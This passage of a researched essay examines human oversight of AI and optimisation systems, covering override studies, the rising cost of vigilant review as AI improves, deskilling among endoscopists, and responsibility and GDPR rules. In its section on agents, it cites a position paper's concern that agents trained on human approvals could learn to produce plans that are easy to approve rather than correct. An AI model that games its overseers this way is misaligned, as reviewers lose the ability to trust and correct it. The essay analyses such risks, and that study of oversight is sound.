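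In two tasks studied by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as examples, people improved the AI's decisions where they were more accurate than the AI and worsened them where they were less accurate. The AI was 73 per cent accurate at both tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. At identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, plausibly because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more reviewers will be less accurate than the AI they review, as people were with the hotel reviews.

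People can make this mistake even when the right choice is on the screen. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) gave 1,408 people an optimisation task, the knapsack problem. Each participant tried to choose the most valuable selection from 18 items without exceeding a weight limit. Most of those in the advice experiment also saw a machine-learning model's selection.

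| Advice | Value of the advice (% of the best possible) | Value of what people submitted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9 |
| Weakest model | 72 | 89.4 |
| Strongest model | 92 | 92.6 |

People greatly improved bad advice but barely improved the best advice. Some submitted a selection worth less than the advice, although the screen showed both values. They would have done better by always submitting whichever was worth more. Software can apply that rule when the objective is easy to calculate and covers everything that matters. The rule would be bad for the Amazon routes, because the model left out the parcel bags.

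Professionals have similar difficulties. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators of hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, but on average the radiologists did no better with the AI than without it. They gave its assessments too little weight compared with their own, and they failed to allow for how often they and the AI were looking at the same evidence.

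Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the scan triples those odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. The AI also raises its estimate because of the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as fresh evidence and triples the odds again, she counts the shadow twice and reaches 9 to 9, or 50 per cent.

### Overseers of a discriminatory system

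The EU's AI Act requires human oversight to protect people's rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether overseers provide this protection. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had performed.

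One group worked without an AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Without an AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. So the warning and the power to override did not protect female applicants, whereas removing gender from the AI's inputs made a clear difference. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, because the professionals still acted on their own preferences and tended to favour applicants from their own country.

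Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, these overseers chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. A high rate of overrides is therefore poor evidence of good oversight, since people may be rejecting recommendations they should accept. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for more guidance on when to override, and said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness if the two conflicted.

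### Do explanations help?

There is only weak evidence that showing reviewers the reasons for a machine's advice stops them from following bad advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI worked together. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the generic AI still influenced them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom work through each explanation, because this takes effort, and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

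A newer analysis suggests that explanations may work if people also find out whether the advice was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the earlier summary. Only 10 included experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. When people received both explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone by 0.3 standard deviations. When people received explanations without the feedback, the pair did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two.

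The positive figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. There is also some contrary evidence from an experiment that researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine. People in it did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

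Reviewers of optimised plans rarely get such feedback, and the explanations they get are often in terms that don't suit them. Specialists usually explain an optimal plan with shadow prices, which show how much the result would change if a constraint changed slightly. These are the same weights used to prove the workshop's plan optimal. The first limit has a weight of 2, so cutting it from 4 to 3 would reduce earnings by 2.

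Even a specialist could misread that number, because raising the limit from 4 to 5 would earn nothing when another limit already prevents the workshop from making more. In *Explainable Optimization* (2026), Aydın, Birbil and colleagues argue that shadow prices are of little use to a nurse who questions her shift or a patient whose operation is late. The nurse wants to know why she got the shift and what would change it. The scheduler wants to know whether the plan will survive a busy day, and a regulator wants evidence that the plan met the rules on discrimination.

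A badly chosen explanation can also do harm. Telling rejected applicants that a younger person would have got the job may be accurate, but it gives them nothing to act on and may only increase distrust. Aydın and colleagues want researchers to test explanations in real workplaces or realistic simulations, and to observe how people use them, not just ask whether they like them. They also suggest accepting a slightly less optimal plan if it is one people can follow, for example by limiting the number of segments in each driver's route.

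The University of Surrey's *We trust AI with life and death decisions* describes another approach, by Wolfgang Garn and Mehrdad Amirghasemi. A machine-learning model is trained on solutions to knapsack problems, and a second step turns what it has learned into plain language. A drone operator might read that the selection contained too many heavy packages, or that battery limits took priority over the value of the deliveries. A company could use the approach alongside its existing optimiser. But the explanations come from a model that has learned to imitate the optimiser, so they could be wrong wherever it does so inaccurately. The university reports no test of whether the explanations help people catch more bad plans.

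Explanations seem most promising when they give the reviewer something she can check. If the dispatcher asks why the van does not visit the pharmacy first, the software could show that this would add 14 minutes, mostly on the ring road. She can add up the times, and she may know that the ring road is closed. A general account of how the solver searches would not help her check the times or the route.

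### Why vigilance gets more expensive as machines improve

Reviewers also need a reason to look carefully. Suppose an AI gets a case wrong with probability p, and a careful reviewer catches the error with probability q. A careless reviewer approves everything. The firm pays W for each correct result. Taking care changes the outcome only if the AI is wrong and the reviewer notices, so it raises her expected pay by pqW. If the effort costs her c, she will take care only if

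pqW ≥ c, or W ≥ c/(pq).

With q = 0.8 and c = 1, the firm must pay at least 12.5 per correct result if the AI is wrong once in 10 cases, and at least 1,250 if it is wrong once in 1,000.

The effort of checking still costs the reviewer only 1, but the payment has to be this large because she would get nearly all of it without checking. If she approves every case unread, she earns 1,250 in 999 cases out of 1,000, an average of 1,248.75 per case. If she checks carefully, she averages 1,249.75, and the extra 1 just covers her effort.

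Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may sensibly respond by delaying the better AI, using it without review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Predictable weaknesses help, because people can then concentrate on the cases where the AI is likely to fail.

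*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved that if pay depends only on which results were correct, the pay needed to keep reviewers careful rises without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. This is because careful and careless reviewers produce almost identical results when the AI is almost always right. The proof covers bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, it must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For other schemes, the proven minimum grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which triples as p falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

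The proof assumes that pay is never negative. In principle, a firm could pay a small flat fee and fine the reviewer 1,250 for each error that gets through. That would give her the same reason to take care and cost the firm much less. But even a careful reviewer would face the fine about once in 5,000 cases, and few people would accept such a contract.

Yin and colleagues propose planting cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus to reviewers who correct it. If 5 per cent of cases are planted and q is 0.8, a bonus of 25 is enough to make careful review worthwhile. The firm then pays an average of 1 per case in bonuses, however rarely the AI makes real errors. The method works only if reviewers cannot tell the planted cases from the others.

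People do not respond to money as predictably as these models assume. Sühr and colleagues offered people bonuses of up to 20 pence for each percentage point they scored above 70 per cent on knapsack problems, and found no effect on performance. But they tested this only on people without machine advice, who had to work to produce any answer, whereas a reviewer can approve a machine's answer without reading it.

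False beliefs about the AI can have the same effect as weak incentives. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically that if people overrate an AI, a better version can make the combined results worse. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so errors remain in 2 per cent of cases. If an upgrade halves the AI's error rate but the reviewer stops checking because she now thinks it is pointless, errors remain in 5 per cent of cases. In this model, people who underrate the AI still benefit from improvements, but more slowly, because they spend too long on each case.

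### Packers who choose a bigger box

Workers in Alibaba's warehouses get instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box, and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, usually by choosing a larger box.

The study distinguishes two reasons why workers depart from the algorithm's packing instructions. Sometimes the worker has a better solution because they know something the algorithm does not. For example, a packer might see that a toy has a fragile corner and needs more padding. In other cases the instructions are too hard to carry out. The algorithm may have found an arrangement in which every item just fits, but the worker can't reproduce it in the time available and uses a bigger box. Overall, the departures made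 packing slower.

The researchers changed the algorithm instead of having the company tell workers to follow instructions more strictly. They used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. On paper, the new instructions use box space less efficiently, but workers can carry them out without starting with one box and switching to another.

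For two weeks in 2018, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. The test involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a university summary of the same study. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

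Many of the overrides were unhelpful decisions, but they provided useful data on where the model of the problem had left out the limits of workers' dexterity and patience. Workers still switched boxes for almost a quarter of the targeted packages under the new algorithm, so it accounted for only part of what they were reacting to.

### Managers who change the price

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested the effect of overrides by blocking them. Its software forecasts demand for each product at 15 levels of discount and sets the price that should earn the most profit, within limits such as a maximum weekly change. Managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace this price with a lower one. They may notice that a style is going out of fashion before this appears in the sales data. However, they set the same discount in every country,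 while the software can set a different one for each.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which managers proposed price changes as usual and the company blocked those changes for randomly chosen groups of products. The managers in the first experiment did not know about it, so they could not change their behaviour in response.

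The first experiment covered only the half of the overrides that looked worst in advance, to limit the commercial risk. The researchers ranked the overrides by comparing the profit margin that the company's software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at its own price. The second experiment covered all of the roughly 650,000 products, and the company blocked every override in the treatment group.

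| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,897, with the least promising overrides | About 650,000, with or without overrides |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| **Effect of blocking, on products with overrides** | | |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237 per cent gain is measured from a low starting point, so it may be a modest amount of money. With the managers' prices in place, one half of these products was making a loss on average. The result applies only to the overrides that the company already expected to do badly.

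When the company blocked all overrides in the first experiment, profit changed little because the good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out. The researchers then split the overrides by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit, and blocking the worse half appeared to increase it, though the increase could have been due to chance. A manager who had seen only the first experiment might have abolished all overrides, including the profitable ones.

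Both experiments lasted about two weeks, which may be too short to judge a discount fairly. Managers sometimes cut prices to avoid having stock left over at the end of the season, and two weeks of profit figures would not include the later loss from unsold stock. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, so the company was assessing its own system.

Zalando could predict which of its managers' overrides would help by using forecasts from the system they were overriding. Huelden and colleagues think this works because a safety limit sometimes stops the software from changing a price quickly enough to reach the deep discount that its own forecast supports. A manager who proposes the same discount provides a second opinion and has the authority to exceed the limit. When an override is far from what the forecast supports, the usual cause may be overconfidence or the habit of setting one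 price for every country. But a good override may also look bad because the manager knows about a new trend that is missing from the forecasts.

### When an override helps

A reviewer reduces a system's errors only if she corrects more than she introduces. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the errors, but she also changes 5 per cent of the 950 correct decisions to wrong ones. That adds about 48 errors, so the total rises from 50 to about 58.

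If all errors are equally costly, and f is the share of correct decisions that she spoils, reviewing helps only if

pq > (1 − p)f.

In this example, f must be below about 4.2 per cent. For a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors must spoil fewer than about 1 correct decision in 1,250. Hardly anyone could meet that standard by redoing the system's calculation and trusting their own answer when it differs.

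A person can improve a system's decisions by using information that the system lacks. A dispatcher who knows that a bridge closed this morning can reject every route across it and accept the rest. She will make few false corrections, and she doesn't need to be better than the software at finding routes. The HIAS caseworker who knew about Amina's cousin would be in the same position, as were the Louisville staff who could see that pupils had no bus home. The physicians and the hotel-review judges had only the same evidence as the AI, so they had to decide whether their reading of it was better than the AI's.

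The most accurate AI is therefore sometimes the wrong one to give a reviewer. Moehring's work suggests that a slightly less accurate AI can produce better joint results if it uses different information than the person does, because the person then doesn't count the same information twice. A firm could also divide the work, with the person supplying facts and the system doing the calculation. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the summary by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

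An organisation can make overrides more useful by asking for the reason each time. If the reason is that a bridge is closed, someone can confirm this and add it to the data so that the next plan avoids the bridge. An override made because a route "looks wrong" may also be right, especially if it comes from someone who has driven the area for years and kept up the skill. But the organisation can find out how often such overrides are right only by letting some of them through at random and comparing the results, as Zalando did.

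## Does reliance erode the ability to do without the system?

A dispatcher's sense that a route looks wrong is much less reliable if she last planned one five years ago. But relying on something one cannot check is not a mistake in itself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that everyone does it and that it is rational. Hardwig, a philosopher, had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that support relativity theory, but still had good reason to believe it because physicists had done the work. A layperson who insisted on working everything out for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

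Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

A layperson can usually test an expert only by asking other experts, which extends her reliance on experts. Hardwig accepts that she may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is protecting colleagues. If even the best experts disagree, she has no rational way to choose between them. The chain of trust can be long, but it must end with someone who has the evidence.

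The same reasoning supports a firm that relies on routing software because it finds better routes than the staff do. However, software may lack some of the safeguards that make it safe to rely on a doctor. A patient can ask a second cardiologist, but a second routing program is of little use if it relies on the same wrong travel times. A surgeon with poor results can lose patients or a licence. A software supplier also has a reputation, but after an update, the product's record may be a poor guide to how it performs now. A patient can also change doctors, whereas Louisville had no other bus plan to use three weeks before term.

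Hardwig's layperson does not need to know because someone else does. If every hospital hands the same task to software, there may eventually be no experts left to ask.

### Three kinds of dependence

An organisation that relies on a system can lose its employees' skill, its bargaining power with the supplier, or its fallback (the staff, manuals and older software that would let it carry on without the system). These losses don't always occur together. A hospital with skilled doctors can still be tied to one supplier, and a firm with no route planners left can still bargain effectively if five suppliers compete for its business.

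Most of the evidence concerns individual skill, often among people who were still learning. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students solved more practice problems with an AI tutor but, once they lost it, scored below classmates who had never had it. It also cites a study in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library saved little time on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared that they could not do parts of their job without AI.

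Documented cases of an organisation losing its fallback are harder to find. Trane's test sites kept their old controller, and Louisville lacked a fallback because of a sudden change, not years of reliance. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) maps the risks of AI agents at work. It attributes 83.5 per cent of the operational failures it lists to agents that fully automate a task, and warns that agents that only assist a worker can slowly erode the worker's skill. The paper counts risks, so it does not show how often such losses happen.

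A customer's bargaining power depends on the cost of changing suppliers. Suppose a firm would have to spend 150,000 to replace its routing system, including data conversion and training. Over three years, its present supplier can charge up to 50,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the firm would save money by switching. In Louisville, it was too late to hire anyone else by the time the final bus routes arrived. Regulators can be in a similar position. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that the EU's AI Office must get much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. These cases are evidence of weak bargaining positions, but they don't show how much Louisville or the AI Office lost as a result.

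### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

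| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Share that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall in the number of adenomas per examination could be due to chance, and detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

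This observational study had no comparison centres without AI, so the season or the mix of patients could also explain some of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that the paper now carries a correction restoring an omitted variable, and that other researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to several letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They said that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

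A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
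| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while the AI was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers saw no lasting gain or loss in either group.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, and point to an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking growths. A change in attention is also more plausible than experts losing a skill within three months. The Norwegian trial ignored small growths, and its experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable loss, since the unadjusted confidence interval for the experienced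 doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

Patients may benefit from AI even if it weakens doctors' unaided skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gains 8.1 points when the AI is on and loses 6 when it is off, its overall detection rate rises as long as it uses AI in more than 43 per cent of examinations.

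But the researchers also note that doctors in those trials may have done worse than usual without AI because they were used to having it. If that accounted for 6 of the 8.1 points, AI would add only 2.1 points to what doctors had achieved before, and the clinic would need to use it in more than 74 per cent of examinations to gain overall. Any firm that runs a holdout has the same problem if the staff who apply the old method are out of practice.

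Less is known about doctors who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures in colonoscopies after such training, but they evaluated only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomised trials, identifies the effect on later unaided performance as the priority for research.

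### How much practice keeps a skill alive?

Singh and colleagues treat skill as a stock that practice builds up and disuse runs down. Let h be the share of the work that people still do themselves, π the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which people learn from failures and γ the rate at which they forget. In the model, people learn only from the failures they deal with, so they gain skill in proportion to φπh. They lose it in proportion to γ(1 − h), because they get no practice on the work they leave to the AI. Skill stays constant when the two are equal, which gives

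h = γ / (φπ + γ).

Suppose γ is 0.1 and φ is 1. If the AI fails in 10 per cent of cases, people must do 0.1/0.2, or 50 per cent, of the work to keep their skill. If it fails in 1 per cent, they must do 0.1/0.11, or 91 per cent. A more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they need to stay involved in more of the work.

In the version of the model where workers cannot change employers, however, a firm that expects a more reliable AI involves its workers less, because it will seldom need them to step in. When workers can leave, a rival employer may benefit from the skills the firm has paid to maintain, but workers may also prefer jobs that build their skills, which gives firms a reason to offer them. Vigilance also becomes more expensive to maintain as errors become rarer.

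The formula follows from the assumptions, and the values of 0.1 and 1 are only illustrative. The model applies to workers less productive than the AI and assumes that better workers lose no skill. Bauer applies the formula to five occupations, using values of a plausible size rather than estimates from data. The required share is 75 per cent for software developers and 92 per cent for radiologists. For radiologists, it stays between 85 and 94 per cent if the forgetting rate is 50 per cent lower or higher.

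Another assumption matters far more. People may also learn by checking the AI's correct answers. If a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure, Bauer's figure for radiologists falls from 92 to 67 per cent. With γ = 0.1 and φ = 1, the change is even larger:

| AI's failure rate | Share of work if only failures teach | Share if correct answers teach half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 15% |
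| 1% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 17% |

The required share still rises as the AI improves, but only very slightly. A firm could reasonably keep 17 per cent of its work for people, but if it had to keep 91 per cent, it would have little reason to buy the AI.

Bauer thinks that people learn little from correct answers, and cites an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7 per cent when it was right. The experiment shows that wrong advice misleads people, but not how much they learn from right advice, which Bauer calls the most valuable quantity in the model to measure. A firm can also simulate failures, as airlines do when pilots practise emergencies in a simulator, so practice need not depend on how often the real system fails.

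### Players who got better

Professional Go players have faced superhuman programs since 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen.

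The players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to break with traditional strategies.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the game may have contributed. Players may also have memorised some of the programs' moves. But professionals compete without a computer's help, so the improvement was in their own play.

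Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people can learn from a superhuman program in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that guided its play, and kept those that were rare in human games and that a different program could learn from examples.

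Four leading grandmasters then solved chess positions based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier positions. Still, the result suggests that even some of the world's best players can learn from a program whose reasoning they cannot fully follow.

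These players used the program to learn rather than relying on it to choose for them. They chose their own move, compared it with the program's and then had to play without help. A dispatcher who accepts a finished route each morning does none of these things. The operators of Google's cooling plants were more like the players, since they picked up new practices from recommendations they had to carry out themselves.

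How a system presents its help can therefore matter as much as the quality of that help. In Hamsa Bastani's experiment with students, a second version of the tutor gave hints instead of answers and largely avoided the later loss. Singh and colleagues report that the oil company Shell requires new employees to frame a problem before they use AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors improved with AI but did not keep the gain, so better results with a system are not evidence of learning. An organisation has to test its staff without the system, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately.

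### Is a skill that nobody needs a loss?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an AI agent tire of repeated approvals. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they understand less of what they approve. If developers then use these approvals to train new agents, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than right.

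Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to give the needs of overseers at least as much weight as the abilities of agents. They propose, among other things, that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

Their paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Its evidence includes people's own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither shows how months of supervising agents affect someone's skill. They suggest the training loop as a possibility but did not observe it.

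Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while its plan is still unfolding, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. Their reply is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

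Another objection is that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the Polish result as "skill reallocation". When AI reliably spots growths, doctors may get less practice at spotting them and focus more on examining the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do next. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly suggests that people might exchange technical skills for better judgement, but concedes that there is no sure way to protect a narrow skill if people always hand the task to the system first.

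People can stop using many skills without harm. No dispatcher could find the shortest 20-stop route by hand, so a delivery firm loses nothing when she stops trying. If its software fails, another program can do the calculation. But the firm still needs someone who notices that the travel times are wrong or that vans cannot park near the market on Fridays. The dispatcher may have learned such things by planning routes and hearing from drivers what went wrong. If she can keep learning them by checking the software's routes, which are mostly right, the firm can safely delegate most of the planning. If she learns only from routes that go wrong, the firm will need to give her much more practice than the software leaves her.

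## Who answers for a recommendation that nobody could check?

Suppose nobody at an organisation notices an error in its data, and the resulting plan injures someone.

Helen, an imaginary planner, works for a home-care agency. Every Friday an optimisation system gives her the coming week's schedule of 900 visits. She has 20 minutes to approve it, or about 1.3 seconds per visit. The system is designed to minimise the care workers' travel time. One patient needs insulin at 8 am, but his record allows a visit at any time before noon because the supplier's form defaults to a four-hour window. The system books him for 11.30, and he ends up in hospital.

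Helen approved the schedule. The agency's director chose the objective and gave her 20 minutes to review it. The supplier chose the default window, and a clerk left it in place.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning while in use may act in ways neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what they do.

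Helen's case has no such gap, because the software did what its data allowed and any of four people could have prevented the harm. The argument is stronger if the software sets the time windows itself. It might learn from past records that patients seldom complain about late morning visits, and so move the insulin visit. Nobody wrote that rule, and the supplier may never have seen it.

The usual reply is that the people who chose the objective and deployed the system remain answerable. On this view, the director is answerable even if she did not foresee this particular visit, because she knew the software would set windows in ways she could not predict, and she could have fixed the times of all visits involving medicine. Employers already pay for many staff mistakes that they could not have predicted.

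Matthias could answer that this reply settles who pays, not who is at fault. If the agency had tested the software thoroughly and fixed the medicine visits, and something unforeseeable still went wrong, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. But the agency would still owe the patient an explanation and a correction, and probably compensation. The reply therefore explains who must answer for the harm better than it explains who is to blame.

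### The person nearest the mistake

In practice, an inquiry may blame Helen because her name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's 2019 account, a human operator who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

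Helen fits the description well. She could have rejected any visit, but she had no realistic way to find the one that mattered. It would be different if the screen had marked the insulin visit in red and she had approved it anyway. The idea does not excuse every reviewer, so an inquiry has to establish what the reviewer could see and how long she had to decide.

Rules that require a reviewer can make this problem worse. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes Ben Green's 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that the policies often assume people can do things that evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission to disagree and enough time to act on it.

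If Helen and the software built the schedule together over dozens of exchanges, she would understand it better and have more chances to spot the insulin visit, but it would be harder to say afterwards whose contribution caused an error. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off between explainability and clear responsibility unavoidable, and warn that many failures of such arrangements are outside the reviewer's control. A log of each exchange could make errors easier to trace, but it would not show whether Helen would have made the same choice without the software's suggestion.

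### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over a system. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. The second, tracing, requires its behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who designed or used it and who understood both what it could do and their own responsibility for its effects.

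The agency failed the tracking condition because the problem model did not represent the reason for the visit, which was that the patient needed insulin at 8. If a doctor had changed the time to 7, the schedule might not have changed.

Tracing is less clear. Helen knew that she was responsible but did not understand the default window. The supplier understood the window but may not have known that the agency would use it for insulin. The director might have understood both if she had asked. If no one person understood all of this, nobody controlled the agency's system in this sense, even though Helen approved every schedule.

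Approving each decision is therefore not enough for meaningful control, and it may not be necessary either. If the agency had made 8 am a fixed constraint for insulin visits, the schedule would have tracked the patient's need without Helen looking at it. The account is more useful for arranging control beforehand than for dividing blame afterwards. Several people may each have understood part of the system, and the two conditions do not determine how much of the blame each should bear.

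### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that the person consents to, decisions necessary for a contract and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

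In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions about drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

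A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

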